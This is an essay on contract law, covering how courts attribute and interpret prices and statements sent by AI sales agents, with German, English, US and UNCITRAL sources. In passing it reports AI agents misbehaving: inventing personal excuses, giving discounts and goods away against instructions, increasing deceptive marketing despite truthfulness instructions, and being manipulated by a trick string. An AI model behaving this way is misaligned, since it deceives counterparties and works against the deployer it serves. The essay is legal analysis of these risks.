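# What a reasonable counterparty may infer from an AI agent's statements and offers

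## Offers and statements that no person has reviewed

Companies and private individuals now use AI agents to deal with other people on their behalf. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that sends messages or takes steps for someone without a person approving each one. Its deployer is the person or company that uses it and for whom it speaks. Agents quote prices, answer customers' questions, make promises and conclude contracts, and the person who receives a message (the recipient, or counterparty) has to decide how to interpret it. In December 2025, for example, the AI developer Anthropic had agents trade the belongings of 69 of its employees. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the agents haggled in everyday language and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and no employee signed off on any of them.

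In an invented example, a pump supplier runs an AI sales agent on its website. A buyer asks for a quotation, and the agent replies that the supplier will sell 100 pumps at €90 each and deliver them in two days. If the buyer replies "agreed", the order comes to €9,000 for pumps that would cost €80,000 to €100,000 elsewhere, and nobody at the supplier has read any of the exchange.

The supplier will probably object that the software set the price. That objection combines three questions that have separate answers. The first is whose message it is. Lawyers call this attribution, which means treating what an automated system does as the act of a particular person. The second is what the message means, which is a matter of interpretation. The third is whether the buyer may hold the supplier to it. This depends on reliance, which means acting on the belief that a statement is true or that an offer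 is meant.

In contract law, an offer is a proposal to contract on stated terms, made so that the other side's agreement is enough to conclude the deal. That agreement is called acceptance. A statement of fact, such as "this model is approved for drinking water", describes how things stand and by itself promises nothing. The agent's quotation looks like an offer, with two-day delivery among its terms, but some quotations merely invite the customer to place an order, and only the wording and setting show which kind this is. A false statement of fact may cost the buyer as much as a broken promise, but the buyer's complaint is then that they believed something untrue.

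### Why an agent can send terms that nobody chose

Somebody enters the figures in a price list, and a vending machine releases a can to anyone who pays the price its owner has set. When either shows a wrong price, somebody entered it wrongly or a part failed. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, UNCITRAL (2025), calls a vending machine deterministic in the guide to its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a text that states can adopt as legislation. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input. A non-deterministic system's output falls within a range of probabilities, and nobody can predict it with certainty in a particular case. Perhaps more usefully for sales, UNCITRAL also distinguishes older systems, which carry out predefined actions, from AI systems, which carry out actions to reach predefined objectives.

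Agents built on language models, as companies usually run them, are non-deterministic because of how developers make the models. Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, then train it further on preferred answers and on ratings of its output. Riedl and Desai (2025) explain in *AI Agents and the Law* that this later training adjusts the model's parameters to make some responses more probable and others less so. It does not give the model a rule against selling a pump for less than €800. Unless the deployer connects the agent to a price database and blocks every figure that is not in it, the agent can quote "€90" simply because that is a plausible continuation of the conversation.

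Riedl and Desai point out that software agents, like human representatives, can also cause surprises because nobody can list every constraint in advance. An instruction to close sales and keep customers satisfied leaves much unspecified, including how large a discount is too large. A human employee fills such gaps using a general sense of what the employer would want, while a model fills them with whatever its training has made probable, which is often sensible but occasionally not.

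Unreviewed offers and statements can sound entirely confident even when the agent has invented the details. The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026) describes research suggesting that chatbots fill gaps in price information with figures that no store has published. Those chatbots do not speak for the stores, so their figures do not bind the stores, but a seller's own agent can fill a gap in the same way. Agents can also invent facts. In Project Deal, an agent arranging for its user to spend a day with a colleague's dog excused a late reply by saying that life had been busy with a move to a new home. Anthropic attributes such invented details to the model playing the part of a human writing online.

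Deployers can narrow the range. UNCITRAL notes that one system may combine deterministic and non-deterministic components, so a supplier can let a language model conduct the conversation while an ordinary program fetches every price. Having the agent check its answers before giving them also helps. Anthropic also had an agent run a small shop in its San Francisco office, and in the first phase the agent answered product requests with low prices and over-optimistic delivery times, much like the pump seller's. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), prompting the agent to check both with research tools before answering made its prices higher, its delivery times longer and both more realistic. But the customer sees only the answer and usually cannot tell whether the agent checked it this way.

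A buyer who sees a printed price of €90 can conclude that someone at the supplier chose that price, even if by mistake. When the message comes from an AI agent, the buyer can safely conclude only that someone decided to use the agent and gave it some instructions. How far the buyer can rely on the message beyond that depends on controls the buyer cannot see.

### Whose message it is

Attribution is the easiest of the three questions, and the other two assume an answer to it. In the United States, the answer dates from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. So can an electronic agent and an individual, as in the pump case if the buyer is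 a person. The drafters wrote in their comment that when machines are involved, the intention a contract needs "flows from the programing and use of the machine", which answers the objection that nobody intended to make the contract.

The comment to section 9 adds that a person's actions include those of the person's electronic agent, which the drafters regard as a tool. If a company's computer issues a purchase order whenever stock runs low, each order counts as the company's act.

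McDermott Will & Emery's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) describes an illustration from the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American case law. A man trains his dog to fetch beer from a shopkeeper, who sends him the bill. When the dog starts making trips that the owner never authorised, he has to pay for those too. The Restatement likewise treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user foresaw.

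The tool view has the practical advantage of avoiding questions about authority, since a tool has none to exceed. With a human salesperson, one would first ask what authority the employer had given, or whether the salesperson had apparent authority, a power to bind the employer that arises when the employer leads the customer to reasonably believe in it. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also insist that AI agents are software, despite the word "agent", and that the incentives and penalties that discipline human representatives do not carry over to them.

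Article 7 of the Model Law, which UNCITRAL adopted in July 2024, reaches much the same result in more detail. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, for instance in the rules of a trading platform, that procedure governs. Otherwise the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The guide lists factors that help to identify this person:

- who deployed the system;
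- who controlled its operating parameters and the action;
- who drew the benefit from the action;
- the nature and purpose of the contract;
- trade usages and the parties' established practices.

A pump supplier that rents its sales agent from a software company is therefore still the likely author of the quotation, because it put the agent to work, set its limits and stood to gain from the sale. Any claim the supplier may have against the software company does not concern the buyer. Under Article 7, the supplier also cannot deny attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.

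Both the Model Law and the American Act attribute the €90 quotation to the supplier, although the Model Law binds nobody until a state enacts it and the American Act predates language models by two decades. Anthropic therefore goes too far, at least on attribution, when it writes at the end of Project Deal that legal frameworks for AI models transacting on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet".

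### What attribution leaves open

That puts the supplier in the same position as if its sales manager had signed the quotation. The buyer does not necessarily win, because a sales manager can also leave out a zero by mistake. Contract law has long had to decide what such a quotation means and whether the recipient may keep the difference.

Both texts leave these matters to other law. Under section 9 of the American Act, the effect of an attributed message depends on its context and the surrounding circumstances, and section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary contract law. Section 10 lets an individual undo a mistake made while dealing with a machine that offered no chance to correct it, but it doesn't give the same right to a company whose machine made the error. The drafters call that a system error and leave it to the general law of mistake, unless the parties had agreed on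 a security procedure that would have caught it. The UNCITRAL text also separates attribution from its legal consequences. It leaves disputes about unexpected outcomes to contract law and, where a state chooses to enact it, to article 8 on unexpected actions.

Small changes to the pump case show that the questions can have different answers. Suppose the agent had written "€90 per pump per month". The message would still be the supplier's, but it would read like an offer to rent. Or suppose the agent plainly offered to sell at €90, and the buyer had paid the same supplier €850 for the same pump a week earlier. The wording is clear, but the buyer's right to insist on it is doubtful. A clear statement of fact can raise the same doubt. If the agent writes that the pump is approved for drinking water but attaches a data sheet that lists it for waste water only, a buyer who trusted the statement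 and ignored the data sheet can hardly complain.

Under the American comment on intention, a supplier that sets up a sales agent and switches it on shows an intention to make sales through it, but it does not follow that the supplier intended to sell at €90. In 1999 this difference was small, because the drafters had in mind a machine that could act only within its preset programming, so any price it sent came from a figure or formula somebody had chosen. They did foresee software that learns from experience and modifies its own instructions, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent. UNCITRAL's delegates later discussed a rule under which the design of the system and the circumstances of its use would show a deployer's state of mind, but they decided against it and left the point to judges. Neither text therefore establishes what the supplier "intended" about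 the price, and a court will have to interpret the quotation by something other than the supplier's state of mind.

### Malfunction and misalignment

An agent may send terms its deployer does not want for two different reasons. One is a malfunction, in which the system fails to work as designed, for example because of a data fault or a wrong price feed. A Toronto car dealership gave this kind of explanation in 2026 after its chatbot, "Quinn", offered a customer $27,162.79 for his BMW, exactly the amount he still owed on it. An employee called to withdraw the offer. According to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026), the dealership said the chatbot had confused the loan payout with the purchase price. The dealership reinstated the offer after the broadcaster CBC got in touch, so the case does not establish any legal rule.

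The other reason is misalignment, where the system works but pursues something other than what the deployer wants. A well-documented example is Anthropic's office shop, where an AI agent was instructed to generate profits. *Project Vend* describes how the agent instead offered metal cubes below cost without researching the price, let customers talk it into discount codes and gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. No price feed had failed, and Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful had led it to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice.

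The mismatch can harm the deployer, if the law enforces an over-generous offer, or the customer, if they believe an untrue sales claim. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for sales in simulated markets and found that a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. This pattern appeared even when the models were instructed to be truthful.

In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. The Autopian's *BMW dealership honors terrible deal made by its AI chatbot* reports that the customer made a counteroffer of $28,000 and the chatbot allegedly replied that this sounded reasonable. The dealership's explanation, a mixed-up data field, accounts for the first figure but hardly for this reply, which looks more like the eagerness to please of Anthropic's shopkeeper.

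The pump buyer is even less able to tell whether the supplier intends the price. A feed that lost a digit would turn €900 into €90. An agent that pursues closed orders at any price might also offer €90, and so might a supplier that wants to clear a warehouse by Friday. The buyer would see the same offer in all three cases, but only in the last does the supplier want the sale at that price.

What the buyer may do with the message therefore depends on two questions. The first is which standard determines the message's meaning: what the supplier wanted, how the software arrived at the figure, or what a reasonable person in the buyer's position would have understood. The second is what information puts a recipient on notice, meaning that it would lead a reasonable person to doubt the message or to ask before relying on it.

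## How a message is read from the recipient's standpoint

The recipient of a message has only the message and its context to work out what the sender meant. If the two later disagree, German and English courts mostly adopt the meaning the recipient could reasonably have understood, and the United Nations convention on international sales leads to much the same result. A court can therefore interpret the pump quotation even though nobody at the supplier chose the price.

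### The order of steps in German law

The German Civil Code has two provisions on interpretation that seem at first to conflict. Under section 133, a court must look for the sender's true intention behind a declaration of intent and not cling to its literal meaning. A declaration of intent is a statement meant to produce a legal result, such as an offer, an acceptance or notice to end a lease. Under section 157, a court must interpret contracts as good faith requires, taking customary practice into account, which points towards what other people may expect.

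The weight a court gives the author's intention depends on whether anyone else needs protection. Nobody has to act on a will while its author is alive, so the author's intention comes first. An offer has a recipient who may well act on it, so a court first asks whether the recipient actually understood what the sender meant. If so, that meaning counts, even if the words mean something else. Neuner's article *Was ist eine Willenserklärung?*, on what makes a declaration of intent, cites the standard example, a 1920 case about a shipment of "Haakjöringsköd". Buyer and seller both thought the Norwegian word meant whale meat. It means shark meat, but they had a contract for whale meat because each had understood what the other meant.

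The sender's meaning also counts if only the sender used the wrong word and the recipient understood what was meant. Neuner imagines a subscriber who cancels the law journal *Jura* but has only ever subscribed to *JuS*. The dealer must realise that the subscriber means *JuS*. Heil (2026) points out in *Die Auslegung von empfangsbedürftigen Willenserklärungen bei Nutzung von Empfangsvorrichtungen* that the recipient only has to recognise the sender's wish, not share it.

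If the two sides had no such common understanding, the court interprets the declaration from the recipient's horizon, asking how a reasonable person in the recipient's position had to understand it, in good faith and with regard to customary practice. According to Heil, the court assumes that this person knows what the recipient knows, as well as the history between the parties, the surrounding circumstances, both sides' interests and the practices of the recipient's trade.

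Heil's main example is a landlord who lets two plots of land, numbers 324/21 and 652/21, to the same tenant. The landlord writes to end the lease of 324/21 but has mixed up the numbers and means the other plot. If the tenant has no reason to suspect the mistake, the letter ends the lease of 324/21. The landlord may then undo the notice for mistake under section 119, but must compensate a tenant who relied on it, unless the tenant knew or should have known of the mistake. If landlord and tenant have always swapped the two numbers in conversation, and the tenant has recently noticed this and said nothing, the same letter ends the lease of 652/21 instead.

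The tenant who knows about the swapped numbers cannot avoid this result by reading the letter literally. The standard is how a recipient *had to* understand the message, so recipients must make an effort to understand it, using what they already know. But a tenant with no reason to question the plot number may take it as written.

Courts use the same standpoint to decide whether a message is a binding declaration at all. Neuner describes a website that advertises a "Gratis Download" in bold type and mentions a charge of €0.49 a minute in small print. A visitor who clicks "Yes, continue!" has not agreed to pay, because an honest operator could only take the click as a wish to keep using the site for free. Occasionally interpretation fails. An order for "two rooms with three beds" could mean three beds or six, and if the circumstances don't show which was meant, the order is void.

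Almost all German lawyers accept that a shared understanding prevails over the words. Mittelstädt (2016), in *Die Auslegung empfangsbedürftiger Willenserklärungen*, argues against it. Heil discusses the objection that a party may later discover what the words objectively mean, rely on that meaning and make arrangements that turn out to be useless. He replies that this party should ask the other side before acting on the discovery. That seems a fair answer, since asking takes little effort and only the party who has noticed the discrepancy can ask. The party who claims that both sides meant something unusual also has to prove it, which limits the exception.

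### The passenger called "not yet known"

On 7 September 2009 a man used an airline's website to book return flights from Dresden via Frankfurt to Larnaca for two people. He entered his own name for the first passenger and typed "noch unbekannt", German for "not yet known", in both the first-name and surname fields for the second. The form warned that customers could not change a name after booking and that the name had to match the passenger's identity document.

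The airline's system sent a confirmation the same day, with "Mr. Noch unbekannt" as the second passenger, and the airline collected €365.42 for both seats. When the customer rang to supply his companion's name, the airline told him that this would be a change of name and that he could only cancel and make a new booking for the second person. He flew alone, then sued for the second fare and for the compensation European Union law gives passengers denied boarding.

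The customer lost in both Dresden courts. The appeal court reasoned that the airline could only take "noch unbekannt" ("still unknown") for the passenger's name, so the parties had a contract to carry a person of that name. This was also, in effect, how the software had processed the entry. The Federal Court of Justice rejected this reasoning in *Flugticketbuchung unter Einsatz elektronischer Kommunikationsmittel* (X ZR 37/12, 16 October 2012). It held that the person or company using a computer system, not the system itself, makes and receives the declarations. A declaration's meaning therefore depends on how its human addressee may understand it in good faith and in line with customary practice, not on how the automated system will probably interpret and process it.

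The court then applied this test in both directions, first reading the customer's entry from the airline's standpoint. Everybody knows that "noch unbekannt" is not a name, so the airline had to understand that the customer wanted to name his companion later. The airline had chosen not to install a check on name entries because of the cost, and it had to be aware that its system would accept such an entry.

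The court next read the confirmation from the customer's standpoint. It repeated the words he had typed, so on the surface it matched his request. But names were final according to the form, and he had no reason to think the airline was making an exception for him. Even the "Mr." apparently came from a default setting he had left unchanged. Nothing in the confirmation suggested more than an automatic response from a booking system he had used for something it was not meant for.

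The parties therefore had no contract for the second seat, because they had not agreed who would sit in it and the airline had made clear that this was essential. Collecting the fare did not create one, and the airline had to repay €182.71, with interest and €36.20 towards the customer's legal costs. It owed no compensation for denied boarding, because without a contract the customer had no confirmed booking for that seat.

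Companies cannot use this judgment to disown their automated messages in general. The court accepted that such a message can conclude a contract if it goes beyond acknowledging an order and announces that the company will carry the order out without reservation. The customer lost because the form carried a warning and the confirmation only repeated what he had entered. If an AI agent had replied "That's fine, just send us the name by Friday", he would have had a much better case, because the reply would have dealt with his request. Whether he should have trusted that reply less because an AI wrote it is a separate question.

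### When no human reads the message

In the airline case, the court asked how a human at the airline had to understand "noch unbekannt", although nothing suggests that an employee read it before the confirmation went out. This approach is consistent with section 130 of the Civil Code, under which a declaration to an absent person takes effect when it reaches them, even if they have not read it. A letter reaches its addressee once it is in the letterbox and the addressee would normally be expected to look there.

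Heil, a law student writing in a journal for legal education, argues that an unread declaration means what a reasonable person with the recipient's knowledge would have understood on opening it at the normal time. By Heil's account, courts and scholars had hardly discussed the question. In the example, a landlord's letter lies in the letterbox for two weeks. An uninvolved stranger would take it to end the lease of plot 324/21. But if the landlord and tenant had always swapped the plot numbers, it ends the lease of plot 652/21, just as it would have if the tenant had read it. Heil argues that the rule on receipt only determines who bears the risk of a letter going unread, so it should not change what the letter means.

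Heil calls this standard the "hypothetical objective recipient's horizon" and fixes it at the moment of receipt, so what the recipient learns later does not change the message's meaning. On this view, a quotation for a pump means the same thing even if the buyer finds out a day later that everyone else charges €900.

Heil has in mind letterboxes, answering machines and email accounts, which only store messages, whereas an AI agent also answers them. The reasoning still applies well to the meaning of the incoming message. Suppose the buyer also uses an agent, which accepts the €90 quotation within a second. A court could ask how the buyer's purchasing manager, knowing what the company has paid for pumps before, would have had to understand the quotation. The Federal Court of Justice has ruled out examining how the purchasing software interpreted it instead.

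Reading a message from the recipient's standpoint also deals with some attempts to trick an agent. A buyer might discover that a certain string of characters makes the supplier's agent confirm any price. A human at the supplier would see gibberish, or perhaps an attempt at manipulation, but not an offer to buy pumps. The string therefore has no contractual meaning, even if the software responds to it reliably.

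The weakness of the approach is that someone has to decide what the imaginary reader knows. A tenant has only one memory to draw on, but a company may have years of invoices in a database that no employee has looked at and its agent may not have searched. The airline judgment helps little here, because anyone who reads German knows that "noch unbekannt" ("still unknown") is not a name. The imaginary reader also has time to stop and question a message, and neither side's software did that.

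### The promisee and the detached observer

English courts reach a similar position without a code. They start from *Smith v Hughes* (1871), about a sale of oats that the buyer believed to be old and the seller knew to be new. Mr Justice Blackburn said that a person is bound by the other party's terms, even without intending to agree to them, if they behave so that a reasonable person would believe they were agreeing and the other party enters into the contract "upon that belief". Oxford University Press' *Audio recording 2.2 transcript*, made for students, gives a simpler example. If two people agree on a kilo of oats, one thinking of new oats and the other of old, they very probably have a contract, because what they are thinking does not really matter.

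Blackburn's "reasonable man" could be a detached observer who gives the words their ordinary meaning, or someone in the position of the promisee, the person who receives the promise. Taken strictly, the first reading would bind both parties to the ordinary meaning even if neither had it in mind, so the buyer of Haakjöringsköd would have bought shark meat. On the second reading, what matters is what this promisee could reasonably believe, given what they knew, and also what they did believe. The phrase "upon that belief" favours the second reading, since someone who never held the belief did not contract upon it.

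Estates Gazette reports a dispute over a 1979 farmland agreement. Two or more would-be farmers wanted to farm the land all year round, but one of them had appeared to ask only for limited grazing rights, and the landowner had understood the request that way. The county court judge concluded that there was no agreement, because the two sides had different things in mind. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Applying *Smith v Hughes*, it gave the request the meaning it had for the landowner who received it and found an agreement for limited grazing rights.

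A promisee's knowledge can also count against them. In a 2011 Court of Appeal judgment, which vLex's *Smith v Hughes* excerpts, a Mr Roebuck "well knew" what terms a Mr Bruno meant to offer. The judgment treats *Smith v Hughes* as authority that someone with this knowledge cannot hold the other party to different terms. A detached observer would ignore that knowledge and consider only the words. In German law, it would settle the meaning at the first step of interpretation.

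The knowledge has to concern the terms, however. According to the headnote in ICLR's *Smith v. Hughes*, a buyer cannot escape the contract just because the seller passively acquiesced in the buyer's self-deception. The seller could keep quiet while the buyer misjudged the oats, but it would have been different if the seller had known that the buyer thought the seller was *promising* old oats. Similarly, a pump buyer who thinks the supplier is foolish to sell so cheaply is in a different position from one who knows that the supplier is not offering that price. The law of mistake governs what follows if the buyer accepts anyway.

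Article 8 of the UN sales convention (CISG), which covers cross-border sales of goods between businesses, combines these ideas. Under its first paragraph, a party's statement has the meaning the party intended if the other party knew of that intention or "could not have been unaware" of it. Neuner cites this paragraph as an expression of the German rule that a recognised intention prevails. Where the first paragraph does not apply, the second gives the statement the meaning a reasonable person "of the same kind" as the recipient would have understood in the same circumstances. The third requires courts to consider all relevant circumstances, including the negotiations, trade usages, and the parties' established practices and later conduct.

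"Could not have been unaware" most naturally describes a recipient to whom the sender's real meaning was plain, and less easily one who would have discovered it only by making enquiries. Because the reasonable person has to be of the recipient's kind, a court may expect a pump dealer to understand more than a company buying its first pump.

### Two winning screens

Two English players sued over the same type of fault and got opposite results. In both games, a random number generator picked the prize correctly, but the animation showed the player something else. The judges had to decide what a player could infer from an automated display that did not match the system behind it.

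On 25 August 2015 Joan Parker-Grennan paid £5 to play a new instant-win game on the website of the National Lottery, which Camelot then ran. Players won by matching a number in the lower half of the screen to one in the upper half. Two 15s flashed, with a prize of £10 under the lower one, and a message congratulated her on winning £10. She noticed that the screen also showed two 1s, which were not flashing, with a prize of £1 million. She took a screenshot and rang Camelot before pressing the "Finish" button. Camelot would pay only £10, so she sued for the £1 million, relying on an instruction to match "any" of the winning numbers.

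In *Joan Parker-Grennan v Camelot UK Lotteries Limited* (2024), Lady Justice Andrews, writing for the Court of Appeal, rejected the claim. Under the game's procedures, which the player had accepted with a click, a winning pair would turn white and flash, a message would then show the amount, and each play could win only one prize. Andrews added that the £10 result should have been obvious to any reasonable player, even one who had not read the procedures. The coding error had put a second pair of numbers on the screen, but the flashing pair and the message both showed a £10 win.

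Corinne Durber was playing Paddy Power's game "Wild Hatter" on 18 October 2020 when three jackpot symbols took her to a second stage, where she spun a wheel. It stopped at the "Monster Jackpot", the segment lit up, and the screen gave the jackpot as £1,097,132.71. The operator, PPB, paid her £20,265.14, the amount of the smaller "Daily Jackpot". Someone had swapped the two jackpots while changing the animations on 1 September, and 13 other players had met the same error before her.

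Mr Justice Ritchie (2025), in *Corrine Peal Durber v PPB Entertainment Limited*, asked what a reasonable person with the background knowledge available to both parties would have understood the rules of the game to mean. Both sides knew that the screen was the player's only contact with the game. Under the rules, she was to spin the wheel "to determine which of the offered jackpot tiers will be won", with no mention of a hidden number generator or a later check. Ritchie concluded that she won what the screen showed. He compared her to a roulette player who bets on 13, watches the ball land there, and does not expect the casino to reply that, according to its computer, the ball is on another number.

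PPB relied on a clause that said its server records overrode what the screen showed. Ritchie found that the clause contradicted the rules of the game, which took priority under PPB's own terms. He held that another clause, which excluded liability for "systems or communications" errors, did not cover a human programming mistake. He would have refused to apply either clause anyway, because PPB had left these unusual and onerous terms in the middle of 45 pages of small print without drawing attention to them. Durber was to receive the full jackpot after the judgment, according to the BBC's *Gardener celebrates £1m win against Paddy Power*.

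The cases differ mainly in what each player could see. Parker-Grennan's screen contained a contradiction, which the flashing numbers and the message resolved in favour of £10. She evidently noticed something odd, since she photographed the screen and telephoned before finishing the game. On Durber's screen, the symbols, the wheel and the illuminated segment all indicated the same result, and the rules confirmed it. Ritchie observed that no error would have been obvious to Durber. Andrews had already suggested that Camelot's position might be harder to defend if flashing lights had announced £1 million and the final screen had confirmed it, and Ritchie thought Durber's facts came very close to this.

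These cases need care when applied to AI agents, because both judges were interpreting rules that the player had accepted before the game began, whereas an agent that quotes a price writes the terms itself. Durber was also a consumer, and Ritchie resolved the doubt about the "systems" clause in her favour partly for that reason. Ritchie's decision is first-instance, while the judgment against Parker-Grennan comes from the Court of Appeal. But neither judge treated the number generator's hidden result as decisive by itself. The outcome depended on whether the screen and the rules agreed with that result, as they did for Camelot but not for PPB.

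### Reading the €90 quotation

Two buyers might receive the pump supplier's €90 quotation. One is a property manager who has never bought such a pump and doesn't know what it costs. The other is a dealer who paid the same supplier €850 for the same pump a week earlier.

A German court would first ask whether the buyer recognised what the supplier actually meant. With an AI agent, there will often be no intended price to recognise, because nobody at the supplier had one in mind for this sale. But if the supplier sells strictly at its list price of €900 and the buyer knows this, the court might read the €90 quotation as an offer at €900. If the buyer merely senses that €90 cannot be right, he has not recognised any other price, and the court has to read the quotation from the recipient's standpoint.

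A reasonable property manager would take the price to be €90, because the wording is clear and nothing gives the manager cause to question it. A reasonable dealer would have doubts, but they would not change what €90 means, so a court may well give the words the same meaning for the dealer and address the doubts under the rules on mistake. The supplier can also draw on the airline case if its website states that the sales agent cannot go below list prices. Like the customer who had read that names were final, the buyer would then have little reason to treat an automatic reply that ignored the notice as the supplier's decision.

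Under *Smith v Hughes*, a detached observer would read the price as €90 in both buyers' cases. From the promisee's standpoint, the supplier is bound at that price only if the buyer believed the supplier was agreeing to it and a reasonable person in the buyer's place would have believed so too. The manager meets both conditions, but a dealer who orders at midnight, hoping nobody will notice before morning, does not meet even the first.

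If the sale crosses a border and the CISG applies, a court has to consider the dealer's purchase at €850 among the circumstances, and a reasonable person of the dealer's kind knows the market. The supplier would still have to show what it intended and that the dealer could not have been unaware of it. A written policy of never selling below cost would help show the intention, but the dealer may never have seen it. The manager's inexperience also matters, provided the manager's company does not normally deal in pumps.

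The outcome may depend on the rest of the screen. If the chat, the order summary and the confirmation all show €90, the buyer resembles Durber. If the summary below the chat gives a total of €90,000 for the 100 pumps, a buyer who saves only the line with €90 is closer to Parker-Grennan. Even with a consistent screen, the dealer is worse placed than Durber was. A jackpot game advertises prizes of a million pounds, so the size of her win gave her no reason for doubt, but anyone who paid last week's price for a pump would find it odd to be offered one at about a tenth of that.

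## Whether knowing that the speaker is an AI changes the reading

The property manager and the dealer know different things about pump prices, but both may know that no person wrote the quotation, because the website calls its chat window an "AI assistant" or because the answer came within a second at midnight. German courts take such circumstances into account. In the airline case, the Federal Court of Justice held it against the customer that the confirmation looked like an automatic response. But that booking system only repeated what he had typed, whereas a language model composes an answer to the buyer's question. The buyer therefore has more reason to treat the answer as a real reply, but still has no assurance that anybody chose the figures in it.

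### Four standards for one message

Under what might be called the employee standard, a court reads the message as if a human employee had sent it. Mik (2026), in *Contractual Deepfakes*, doubts that language models can draft useful contracts, but accepts that the objective theory of contract, which judges the parties by their outward conduct, is "indifferent to the technical provenance" of a text. Penné (2024), in *Die analoge Anwendung von § 305c Abs. 2 BGB auf die Auslegung*, a dissertation on automated declarations, starts from the same position in German law, where sections 133 and 157 of the Civil Code apply whether a program or a person produced the words. The legal scholar Oliver, as summarised by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, goes further and argues that anyone who sets up an AI program to contract for them makes an open offer to deal on whatever terms the program proposes.

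An informed-reader standard would interpret a message as a reasonable person would if they knew that an AI sent it. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) comes closest to defending this standard. It would bind the deployer by default, but not if the counterparty knew or should have known that the agent was exceeding its authority. What the counterparty should have known depends partly on what kind of speaker they were dealing with.

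Under a system standard, the meaning of an agent's statement comes from its design and settings, such as its instructions, its price database and any minimum price. The Dresden appeal court reasoned in roughly this way about the airline's software. The standard works best for automatic pricing. As Gilbert + Tobin explains, an airline may not know which fare its algorithm will quote, but it chose the formula, so it can be said to intend the result. The Singapore courts also looked to the programmer in a dispute over trading programs, although they were deciding what a party knew about a mistake, not what a message meant.

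Finally, under a human-intent standard, the message expresses the deployer's will only if a person intended it. The contracts scholar James Toomey comes closest to this position. Scholz, another scholar whom Gilbert + Tobin quotes, similarly argues that vague instructions to an algorithm do not show enough intent to support a promise. But Scholz concludes that the law should treat algorithms as "constructive agents" of the company, which is closer to the employee standard.

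Applied to the pump supplier's €90 quotation and to an unremarkable one of €850, the standards give these results:

| Standard | €90 per pump | €850 per pump |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | An offer at €90, though the dealer may suspect a slip | An offer at €850 |
| Informed reader | An offer at €90, but the dealer has a further reason to doubt that the supplier wants the sale | An offer at €850, unless every AI message counts as provisional |
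| System | No offer if the supplier had set a minimum of €800; unclear if it had set none | An offer if the figure came from the price database; unclear if the model guessed it |
| Human intent | No offer, because nobody chose the price | No offer either, unless a person entered the price or the parties had agreed to accept the agent's figures |

Releasing the supplier from a price of €90 is easy to justify, but a standard that also undoes the ordinary sale at €850 would make the agent useless for selling. The human-intent standard undoes that sale whenever the agent works out the price itself. The system standard upholds it if a database supplied the €850 but leaves it in doubt if the model guessed the price correctly, and the buyer cannot tell which happened. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has ruled out the system standard, but the settings can still be evidence of what the supplier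 wanted, which matters if the buyer knew about them.

### Toomey's zombies and Hoffman's reply

Toomey (2026) uses AI to attack the objective theory in *Zombies, AI, and the “Objective” Theory of Contracts*. In one example, which Hoffman recounts in *Agentic...Zombies?*, one language model offers 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another replies, "You got a deal!" An onlooker would see an agreement, so under a strict objective theory the courts should enforce it. Toomey thinks this result is absurd and concludes that the strict theory must be wrong.

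One of Toomey's reasons is that a language model is not trying to communicate anything, while some philosophers of language hold that words mean what a speaker is trying to communicate. A more popular view is that a well-formed sentence has a literal meaning whoever produces it. Even so, the sentence counts as communication only if there is an intentional source somewhere. If clouds drifted into the shape of a sentence, nobody would have said anything. Mik similarly argues that models capture how words relate to each other but not how they relate to the world.

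If asserting something requires an intention that an AI model lacks, an AI agent cannot itself assert that a pump is approved for drinking water. The supplier may still assert it through the agent, much as a shop makes a statement by putting up a sign. The comparison is imperfect, because a shopkeeper has usually read the sign. But a company that assigns an agent to answer customers' questions intends those customers to take the answers as information from the company. That intention seems to be enough for the customer's purposes, even if the model has none of its own.

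Toomey's other reason is that the usual justifications for enforcing contracts, such as personal autonomy and reliance, all refer to people's mental states. Toomey therefore prefers a theory that Hoffman credits to Larry Solan, in which outward signs matter as evidence of what people really agreed. Under this theory, a court ignores a seller's later claim to have been joking because it distrusts the claim, not because the seller's intentions are irrelevant. Toomey would also enforce a deal between two people who had agreed beforehand to accept whatever a model produced.

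Hoffman largely accepts the theory but objects that the example of two models talking to each other is unlike any case a court will see. In practice, a company authorises the agent without authorising the particular transaction. In one of Hoffman's scenarios, a procurement agent completes 12,000 purchases over a weekend and, because of a configuration error, accepts a clause requiring its deployer to indemnify the suppliers. On Monday the company takes the goods and pays the invoices as usual. There are people on both sides, and the suppliers have shipped goods, so there is plenty of reliance to protect.

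Hoffman also replies that section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act already recognises contracts that no individual reviewed, and reads the federal E-SIGN Act the same way. Toomey calls attributing such contracts to a person a fiction that needs its own justification. Hoffman answers that the fiction determines which human is responsible for an automated transaction, and that denying enforcement altogether would reject the judgment of 49 state legislatures.

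Hoffman's reply succeeds against the human-intent standard under American law. It does not help a court choose between the employee and informed-reader standards, because the Act leaves the meaning of a message to its context and to ordinary contract law. Toomey's preferred theory is surprisingly useful for that choice. If outward signs are evidence of what somebody agreed to, their weight should depend on how they were produced. A price that a sales manager typed is fairly good evidence that the supplier wants to sell at that price, but an identically worded price that a model generated without a price list is weaker evidence.

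### The argument for discounting

This suggests a general argument for giving less weight to what AI agents write:

1. A recipient may infer from a message only what is likely, given what the recipient knows.
2. AI agents make errors that employees do not make.
3. The same words therefore support weaker inferences when an AI agent sends them.

The first premise is right about what it is reasonable to believe, but it has less to do with meaning. Knowing that an AI wrote "€90" does not make it mean a different price, and neither do the dealer's other doubts. The discount therefore matters mainly for reliance and the rules about mistake.

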